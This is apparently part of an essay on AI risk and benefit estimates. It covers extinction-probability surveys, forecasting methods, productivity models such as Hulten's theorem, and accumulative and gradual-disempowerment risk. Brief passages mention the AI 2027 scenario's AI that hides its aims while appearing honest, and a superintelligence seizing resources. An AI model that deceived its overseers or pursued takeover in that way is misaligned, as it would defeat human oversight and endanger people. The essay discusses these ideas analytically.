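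It isn't obvious whom to believe. The superforecasters have the better general record, but the tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared, and they turned out to have underestimated AI. They gave a 2.3 percent chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. The experts also underestimated that chance, at 8.6 percent. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts, it found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on extinction. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months, both groups in the institute's newer panel raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040.

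Single estimates from well-known people vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some that run from under 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures often answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets out three from people who have worked at leading AI companies:

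- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent;
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent and gave no date;
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still think extinction unlikely.

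### Small numbers, large differences

The third row of the table repeats the pattern from Istanbul. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be likelier than extinction through AI in general. Yet the researchers asked the narrower question gave a median of 10 percent, twice that of the researchers asked the broader one. Here too, different people answered the two versions, and mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to picture.

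The wording of the question affected the dates even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked, because people have little feeling for the difference between 1 percent and 0.001 percent. Karger and colleagues also surveyed members of the public. When they asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was a few percent. When they first gave examples of rare events with their odds, such as death by lightning, the median fell below one in a million. An error of one percentage point matters little in a forecast of next year's inflation,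 but it can account for most of an estimate of extinction risk.

The combined probability also depends on how the estimates are averaged. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 50 percent, the arithmetic mean is 25 percent, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 2.2 percent. The highest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives so much weight to low estimates that a single zero would make the result zero. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, an expected-utility calculation should use 25 percent. If both estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence, there is a stronger case for a figure nearer 2.2 percent. A median avoids the choice by ignoring how extreme the outlying estimates are, but in this subject those estimates account for much of the expected loss.

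News coverage can also confuse the two kinds of average. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent as the mean, when the mean was over three times higher.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer before the talks was around 50 percent, though the question was worded slightly differently from the one in the AI Impacts survey. People who go to such events are more worried than most, as noted in the study of the event. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, so its sample might also be skewed, though less so and in either direction.

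Agreement among estimates doesn't prove much by itself either. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human experts. The researchers warn that these aren't independent judgments, because the models have probably absorbed the published polls. People also read the polls, so their estimates may not be independent either. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

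### Scenarios without numbers: the climate precedent

If the figures are this fragile, scenario writers might do better to publish none. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel on the subject, took this approach in 2000, when it published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees by 2100.

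Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* in 2001 that experts should estimate how likely 5.8 degrees of warming is. A government needs some idea of that likelihood to decide how much to spend on avoiding such warming. If the experts refused to give an estimate, he argued, people with less knowledge would make up their own figures.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. Natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated experiments, but the twenty-first century can't be repeated. Emissions depend on choices about technology, population and policy that people have yet to make, and these choices affect one another. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that experts' opinions, once expressed as probabilities, would hide the uncertainty they were meant to describe.

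Their point about repetition goes too far, since people sensibly give odds on elections and trials that happen only once. Their point about choice is better, because a government can't treat the probability of high emissions as fixed when its own decision will change it. But this is an argument for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of 5.8 degrees without new climate policy, and Schneider could have accepted those. Conditional probabilities work for AI too. A figure with stated assumptions about regulation, like Williams's, is more useful to a government than one without them, like Irving's.

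Later events confirmed Schneider's fear. In 2011 climate modellers published a new set of four pathways, the highest of which, RCP8.5, was named for the extra heating it implied by 2100 (8.5 watts per square metre). It came without a probability, and many researchers, officials and journalists called it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020, arguing that RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to rise fivefold by the end of the century. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3 degrees of warming, well below what RCP8.5 implied. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year, noting that total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1 percent. They considered it still the best guide up to the middle of the century.

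These positions conflict less than they seem to. Total emissions under the four pathways differed little in the first fifteen years, so a match with RCP8.5 until 2020 was weak evidence about 2100. The worst outcomes were projected for later years, which nobody could check yet.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* raises the same problem on a shorter timescale. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace for each measurable prediction. It found that progress overall was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

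The 65 percent figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion predicted. The figure also depends on the method. It is an average by category, chosen because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it is less flattering than a plain average of all 15 (75 percent) or the median (84 percent).

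*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group that summer, raised the range to 70–90 percent, and Kokotajlo worked with about 75. The group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so the higher range doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up relative to the scenario. The group thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate and its mid-2026 chapter less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI that a leading company would prefer to its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The group now makes clear that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible.

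Kokotajlo also wrote a forecast in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, though it also lists several misses. Its author, Scott Alexander, helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Together the two records are good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on how fast AI will advance, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

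Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was likelier under the first:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Here H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses and E is the evidence. The race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* share the same story until late 2027. The events before the split are equally likely under both endings, so the last fraction is 1. Even if every prediction in the early chapters came true, the odds between the endings would not change.

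The early chapters can still affect the estimated risk indirectly. Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance to progress of the *AI 2027* kind and thinks half of such futures end in catastrophe, for a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were three times as likely under that scenario as under the alternatives, the chance of such progress rises to about 43 percent and the risk of catastrophe to about 21 percent. The estimated risk has roughly doubled, but it still depends on the reader's original guess of one half.

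Even the first of those updates is open to dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. But a person can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off if they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Other dated forecasts have a similar gap between early results and the larger claims. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, marks some of the early claims right or wrong but lists the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "pending".

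A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that revenue and benchmarks could be graded, but not whether the models were aligned, because alignment remains a claim until something goes badly wrong. The danger in *AI 2027* comes from an AI that hides its aims, and as long as it succeeds, it would score about the same for honesty as an AI with nothing to hide.

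## How small efficiency gains are added up

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is hard to estimate, but researchers can test many of its everyday benefits in trials. For example, AI might help a programmer finish a routine job sooner or a doctor spend less of the evening typing up notes. Each gain is small, so the case for steady improvement depends on there being many of them. If AI saved ten minutes a day for each of 100 million workers, it would free over four billion hours a year, equal to the annual working time of about two million people. This saving would recur every year and does not depend on a singularity.

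In 2011 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "protopia" for a world that gets slightly better each year, perhaps by 1 or 2 percent, without ever reaching a final state. He thinks utopia is impossible, because progress needs problems to solve, and that it would be boring anyway. In his account, roads, libraries, laws and medicine all came from slow compounding. A society that improves by 1 percent a year is 2.7 times as well off after a century, and at 2 percent it is 7.2 times.

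Kelly acknowledges that the gains come with new problems. Ships brought shipwrecks, cheap food brought obesity, and he expects AI to bring the greatest problems of any technology so far. He says the world could be 49 percent bad and 51 percent good and still be making progress. But a difference that small is easy to misjudge. On Kelly's figures, if the bad part were 5 percent larger than it looked, it would outweigh the good. He also says that protopia "only works if the compounding is not interrupted", and gives an asteroid strike and a nuclear war as examples of interruptions.

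He offers no way of measuring the 1 or 2 percent. Economists have one, at least for the gains that show up as output.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten worked out how an improvement in one part of an economy affects the whole. For small changes, the economy-wide productivity gain is the sum of each activity's gain weighted by its share of the economy:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i\, a_i$$

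Here aᵢ is the proportional fall in the cost of activity i, and sᵢ is spending on that activity as a share of GDP. TFP is total factor productivity, and a small change in its logarithm is almost the same as its percentage change.

Suppose an economy spends 100 on producing everything, including 5 on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10 percent cheaper. If everyone carried on as before, the same output would now cost 99.5. That frees labour and capital worth 0.5 to make something else, a gain of 0.5 percent, which is bookkeeping's share of spending multiplied by its cost saving (0.05 × 0.10). In practice firms will also rearrange their work, for instance by doing more bookkeeping. But they were already using the cheapest mix they could find, and small shifts near that point save almost nothing, just as a few steps from the bottom of a valley hardly change a walker's height. The formula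 therefore leaves out the rearranging. It depends on the economy being efficient to begin with and on the change being small.

Cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper, so the right weight for the steel industry is its total sales divided by GDP. The blog post *AI and productivity* (2025) points out that these weights add up to more than one, because an improvement in one industry spreads to its customers. Economists who study AI usually look at tasks rather than industries and weight each task by what employers spend on it.

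### Two-thirds of a percent in ten years

The best-known estimate of this kind is also one of the lowest. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, concluded that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, built the figure from other people's measurements, most of which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* lists:

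- about 20 percent of US job tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them;
- firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of those within ten years;
- AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27 percent.

Labour accounts for roughly half the cost of these tasks, and a share of 0.53 reproduces his total:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066.

That gain would be worth about 200 billion dollars a year in today's US economy, or 600 dollars per American. It would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, under a quarter of the 0.3 points shown by the Dallas Fed's green line. MIT quotes Acemoglu as saying, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," though he also called it disappointing.

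The 0.5 in that remark reflects a further reduction for hard tasks. The trials behind the 27 percent mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn, where it is clear what a good result looks like. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives transcribing audio as an example. Diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person is harder, because success depends on context and may take years to show. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on such tasks, which lowers the ten-year total to less than 0.53 percent.

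Readers often mistake the ten-year total for an annual rate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned against this when the first draft gave a figure of 0.71 percent, and added that 0.71 points a year would have been a plausible estimate. Two years later, AI Frontiers compared the same 0.71 percent with the economist Anton Korinek's scenario of 18 percent annual GDP growth and called the difference 25-fold. Because the 0.71 percent is spread over ten years, the difference between the annual rates is about 250-fold.

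Acemoglu's weakest input is probably the 23 percent. It comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, and he applies it to every kind of exposed task. The true share for language models could well be higher, because an office can start using one with a subscription, whereas a bakery that wants a camera to inspect its loaves may need a custom-built system. Even if the share were 100 percent, the total would be only 2.9 percent, so raising this input alone can't make the estimated gain transformative.

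Other objections concern what he left out. He excluded improvements to work that machines already do, such as managing stock or catching card fraud, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks. He also excluded useful new tasks that AI might create, and faster science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. These are large exclusions for a paper on the macroeconomics of AI. Electricity and better machine tools, for example, made existing machinery more productive and transformed industry. The figure is best read as an estimate of the savings from using roughly the AI of 2023 on existing jobs.

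### Eighteen percent from the same formula

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek also used Hulten's theorem. In a passage quoted in *AI and productivity*, they suppose that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy's value added. Multiplying the two gives an economy-wide gain of 18 percent.

The two results differ by a factor of 27. The table rearranges Acemoglu's inputs so that both calculations start from spending on labour.

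| | Acemoglu | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost of work that AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 10.6% | 60% |
| Part of that work on which firms use AI | 23% | 100% |
| Gain where they use it | 27% | 30% |
| Total | 0.66% | 18% |

The gain per task is almost the same in both columns, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect. A better trial of how fast people write with a chatbot would do little to settle it.

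Baily and his co-authors introduce the 60 percent and the 100 percent with "for instance", as illustrations rather than measurements, and give no date by which the gain would arrive. The 60 percent also looks too high. In the Anthropic Institute's model of September 2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that all labour earns 60 percent of income and that cognitive occupations account for 62 percent of that. That makes cognitive work about 37 percent of the economy, so a 30 percent gain on it adds up to 11 percent overall.

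The 100 percent figure refers to adoption. AI may eventually be adopted that widely, but electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20, according to AI Frontiers. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans has to deal with device regulators and insurers, and work out who pays when the software misses a tumour. But AI might speed up its own adoption by helping with the paperwork, which electricity couldn't do.

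### Tasks that need one another

Most products need many tasks, so a firm that speeds up one soon has to wait for the others. Simply adding up the gains from each task leaves out this dependence. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the rest.

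Suppose that AI reduces the cost of a share s of all activities to a fraction c of what it was, while everything else stays the same. If σ is the same between all activities, output changes by the factor

$$\frac{Y_1}{Y_0} = \left[\,1 - s + s\,c^{\,1-\sigma}\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table applies this to 30 percent of the economy, with σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use.

| Fall in the cost of the affected 30 percent | Gain by Hulten's sum | Gain when tasks are complements |
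|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 58% |
| 100% (the work becomes free) | no limit | 104% |

The two methods agree for small savings, as the theorem implies. Their results diverge as the saving grows, because the weights change. When the affected work costs a tenth of what it used to, its share of spending falls from 30 percent to 12 percent, so further savings on it add less to output. Even if AI did that 30 percent of the work at no cost, output would only about double. On these assumptions, the unlimited growth shown by the Dallas Fed's red line would require machines to take over every task that production can't do without.

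The correction can also raise the estimate. Some studies put σ above 1, which would mean buyers shift heavily towards the cheaper work. With σ = 2, a 90 percent fall in cost would raise output by 270 percent, far more than Hulten's sum gives.

AI Frontiers describes a similar effect between industries, which the economist William Baumol identified. Where productivity rises quickly, prices fall, and a growing share of spending goes to the services that have improved least, such as health care and education. If AI greatly raises productivity in software but barely changes nursing, nursing will make up a growing share of the economy.

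### A higher level or faster growth

The gains counted so far each happen once. AI would matter far more if it also helped people make discoveries, because it might then raise the rate of growth. *AI and productivity*, by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, gives an example. If productivity normally grows by 2 percent a year, and AI makes the people responsible for that growth 20 percent more productive, the rate rises to 2.4 percent. The paper says the economy would be 5 percent larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been, though the arithmetic gives 4 percent. If the higher rate lasted, the gap would be 22 percent after fifty years and 48 percent after a century. A barely noticeable change in the growth rate could therefore eventually outweigh all the gains in Acemoglu's sum.

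Whether the rate stays higher depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Korinek and colleagues assume that they get harder:

$$g_A = \nu\, R^{\lambda}\, A^{\phi - 1}, \qquad \phi < 1$$

In this equation, g is the growth rate of the stock of ideas A, R is the amount of research, and ν and λ are constants. As A grows, the same amount of research increases it by a smaller percentage. If an economy permanently raises its research by 10 percent, its stock of ideas eventually becomes about 3.5 percent larger than it would have been, and then grows at the old rate again. This takes decades. Even in the model's extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

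That figure is probably too low, as the paper acknowledges. AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research in the model, so it speeds research up only by making the economy richer. The model has no equivalent of a laboratory that puts a million copies of an AI researcher to work, and new ideas in it never help to automate anything. (The gains from AI improving itself enter only through the assumptions about how capable AI becomes.)

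When AI Frontiers reviewed the evidence in May 2026, national statistics showed little sign of faster discovery. The AI system AlphaFold had cut some work on protein structures from months to hours, but patents per American researcher showed no clear change and drug approvals took as long as before. Scientific results often take years to appear in such figures, so they are weak evidence against a speedup that may have only just begun.

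### Health and free time

Adding up gains in GDP leaves out some benefits because they aren't output. If AI helps a doctor find a cancer early, the patient may gain ten years of life, but GDP includes only the cost of the treatment, which might be lower than for a late cancer. GDP also leaves out the free afternoon of a worker who finishes early and goes home.

These amounts could be as large as the gains that economists do count. If AI saved each of 250 million American adults one hour a week on forms, tax returns and shopping, and an hour of free time were worth 20 dollars, the total would be 260 billion dollars a year, more than Acemoglu's 200 billion. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of benefit out of their model because GDP mostly excludes unpaid work at home.

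The official sum may also be too high, because GDP includes things that people would be better off without. Acemoglu tries to allow for harmful new tasks such as online manipulation. A complete account would need prices for health, leisure and harm, and those prices are more open to dispute than the price of bookkeeping.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues put most of these pieces into one model of the US economy up to 2030. Its central calculation is still Hulten's, which here multiplies four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of instances of those tasks in which people actually use it, and the gain from each use. An instance is a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. The simulations then use exact solutions, which allow for tasks being complements.

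All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect 14 percent of tasks, judging by how people use Anthropic's AI system, Claude. People use AI in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
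| Productivity gain on each instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the baseline | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the baseline | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the baseline | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Average wage above the baseline | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
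| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, but it arrives by 2030 rather than over a decade. AI does 4 percent of the economy's work, compared with his 4.6 percent, and productivity rises by about the same amount. Compared with the modest scenario, the extreme one multiplies the reach of AI by 2.5, its use by 3 and the gain per use (measured in logarithms) by 2.7, which together make the total 20 times as large. People who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore disagree widely about the total.

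GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms invest in extra computers and other equipment to do the automated work. The GDP figures therefore somewhat overstate the benefit. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger. Capital starts at about three and a half times annual GDP and wears out at 5 percent a year, so replacing the extra equipment costs about 2.4 percent of GDP every year. Those 2.4 points are included in the 8.3 percent GDP gain but can't be consumed. The result also depends on how readily investors supply the capital. Varying that assumption alone moves the extreme scenario's gain from 21 to 43 percent.

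A gain for the whole economy can also include large losses for some workers. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the entire increase in income. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent below the baseline, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent above it. Transfers of about 9 percent of GDP could keep cognitive workers' income at its baseline level and still leave everyone else much better off, but Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on that scale in response to new technology have no precedent. They also describe a worse case, in which AI replaces many workers without being much better than they are, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the baseline, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

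Because the scenarios come without probabilities, the model can't supply an expected gain. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reader gives the modest scenario a 60 percent chance, the substantial one 30 percent and the extreme one 10 percent. The expected gain in GDP is

0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32.4 ≈ 6.7 percent,

and nearly half of it comes from the scenario with a 10 percent chance. An argument that begins with small and well-tested gains can easily end up depending on a large and speculative one.

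Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reported that the model leaves out catastrophic risk. It also reported a warning that same week from three Anthropic researchers that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the extreme scenario, one of the model's three, AI does nearly a third of all the work in the economy, most of it without a human worker. If highly capable, independent systems are dangerous, this scenario probably omits the most risk, and it is also the one with the largest gain.

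### What Americans expect

For the same paper, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker will take to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model.

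The median implied GDP gain was 8.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the gains ran from 3 to 19 percent. The median respondent expects AI to be more capable than that scenario assumes, handling six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional, but less likely to replace workers. Opinions varied widely. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time at all, even on a task suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. Forty percent said AI would never make a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and nearly as many expected one by 2030.

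The GDP figures come only from the 3,259 people, about 30 percent of the sample, who gave an answer other than "not sure" to all five questions. These people may not be typical. The survey helps show what the public expects, but it can't confirm the substantial scenario, because most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast AI will spread.

### From faster tasks to finished products

The argument for adding up small gains depends on time saved on a task turning into something people want. The evidence so far suggests that much of the saved time does not. Estimates based on conversations with Claude imply that it lets people do tasks about five times as fast. Workplace trials and data from the firms that use AI most show gains of roughly 35 to 57 percent, and Korinek and colleagues base their starting values on these. A conversation log records how quickly a draft appeared, but not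 the time people later spent checking it, fixing it or waiting for a colleague to approve it.

In software, the size of the gain from AI depends on what is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. The gain to users may be smaller still.

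Complementary tasks could explain the first drop. If writing code takes up 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and review take as long as ever, the whole job takes 77 percent of the time it used to:

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77.

That allows 30 percent more releases. The 36 percent was chosen to fit, so the calculation shows only that the two findings are compatible. Other explanations are less favorable to AI, such as that it produces more code than the job requires. The gap might also shrink as AI gets better at testing and review, in which case the early figures would understate later gains.

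Downloads raise a separate problem, because people have only so much time to try new software. If ten new apps compete for the users that one would have had, the other nine may add very little. Other work isn't limited in this way. If a hospital clears its backlog of scans twice as fast, the patients who are waiting get their results sooner.

National statistics can't yet be used to tell how much of these gains reaches the wider economy. With the mid-2026 starting values, Hulten's sum gives a total gain in TFP of between 0.25 and 0.4 percent since 2024. Spread over about two years, that is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity, so the weak growth in TFP since the debut of ChatGPT is compatible with all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which hardly differ before the end of 2027. After that, the gaps between them should become large enough to measure,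 unless a recession or another shock hides them.

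## How small harms add up

AI's small harms add up, just as its small gains do. A convincing fake video, a few lost jobs or the emissions of one data centre may matter little alone, as may ten minutes saved on a report. A comparison that weighs the small gains only against a sudden disaster therefore leaves out some of the harm. Small harms can also make a large disaster more likely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI misinformation, which weakens institutions and so makes them worse at overseeing AI safety.

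### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Some definitions exclude the second kind. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

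Her mechanism has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as a wave of fake news, a hacked utility or a trading error.
2. Each disruption spreads to whatever depends on the damaged part. It reaches only some of society, whereas a superintelligence could reach all of it.
3. The disruptions reinforce one another. For instance, a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
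4. Society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption does more damage than the last.
5. Beyond some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would have survived makes one system after another fail.

An invented example shows how simple addition could understate the combined risk of small harms. Suppose that a severe shock has a 0.1 percent chance of causing permanent collapse, and that each of ten disruptions multiplies the chance by 1.5. The first disruption adds 0.05 percentage points. Ten increases of that size would bring the chance to 0.6 percent, but the ten disruptions together raise it to 5.8 percent, and the tenth alone adds 1.9 points. Someone who tested each disruption separately against today's society would call all ten negligible. Repairs compound in the same way. If society undid five of the disruptions before the shock, the chance would be below 0.8 percent.

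Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

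The scenario is less persuasive than the mechanism. Under Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest shock could be enough to cause collapse, but the scenario's simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. She also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since humanity carried on after earlier civilisations collapsed. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered, partly because vaccines and knowledge spread through the same connections.

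Kasirzadeh accepts that accumulative risk is hard to model mathematically. She wants regulators in different sectors to watch for it together, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She also sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than decisive risk. She may be right, but this doesn't establish how likely either risk is.

### One decision in both columns

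*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe, with no final shock and no AI plotting against anyone. It argues that an important reason economies and governments serve people fairly well is that they need people. People keep control explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because firms can't produce anything without workers, and states can't function without taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. States have educated citizens and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

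Suppose a company replaces a clerk who costs 60,000 dollars a year with an AI system that costs 20,000 and does the same work. The company saves 40,000. If the clerk finds another job in which she produces as much as before, the country gains 40,000 too. If she never finds one, the country is worse off by the 20,000 spent on work she could have done (leaving aside the value of her free time). Economists can measure all of this, but they have no comparable way to measure the other effect, which is that the company and the tax office now depend on one fewer person.

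One clerk makes no difference to the balance of power, and nor does the next. But Kulveit and colleagues see several reasons for the replacements to continue:

- companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't;
- AI systems are quick to copy, while a human expert takes years to train;
- employers of people have to deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI;
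- people stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes the switch to AI more necessary.

As AI replaces more people, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace even more people. Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limits how destructive they can be, but AI systems could keep one going without them.

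Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because supplying people is no longer profitable. The early stages might look like a success. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so good pay in the first years of automation would be weak evidence that all was well.

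The gain and the harm are hard to tally separately because the same automation produces both. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, US GDP is 32 percent above the baseline and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. An economist would count the higher GDP as a benefit. According to the disempowerment argument, the fall in labour's share is a sign that people are losing influence, and most of the benefit depends on that fall.

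### Ownership, votes and rules

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, and then to people who can't afford to survive. If poverty is the main danger, shares in AI companies or a basic income could block that path even if nobody had a job. Many pensioners already live well without working, and few people think they have lost control of society.

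Kulveit and colleagues agree that ownership and transfers could keep people comfortable, but doubt that these would keep people in charge, because AI systems may act too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise them. A shareholder who can't understand what a company is doing has a claim on its profits but little say in its decisions. The pensioner example is also less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners live in a society that still depends on their children's work. Many people own almost nothing and would need transfers, which depend on politics.

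People without jobs can still vote, so a majority could tax AI companies heavily and share out the money. It has strong reason to do so while governments still need its work and cooperation. Elections work partly because a government that ignored them would face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might not obey. If machines did the work and the policing, a government could ignore elections at less risk. How much this would weaken the right to vote is uncertain, since officials also respect elections out of habit and conviction.

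Regulation could slow the replacements, for instance by taxing AI as heavily as labour or by requiring that humans make certain decisions. But a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That seems too pessimistic about the early stages, when taxes and ownership schemes need no new technology and voters still have leverage, but more convincing about the later ones.

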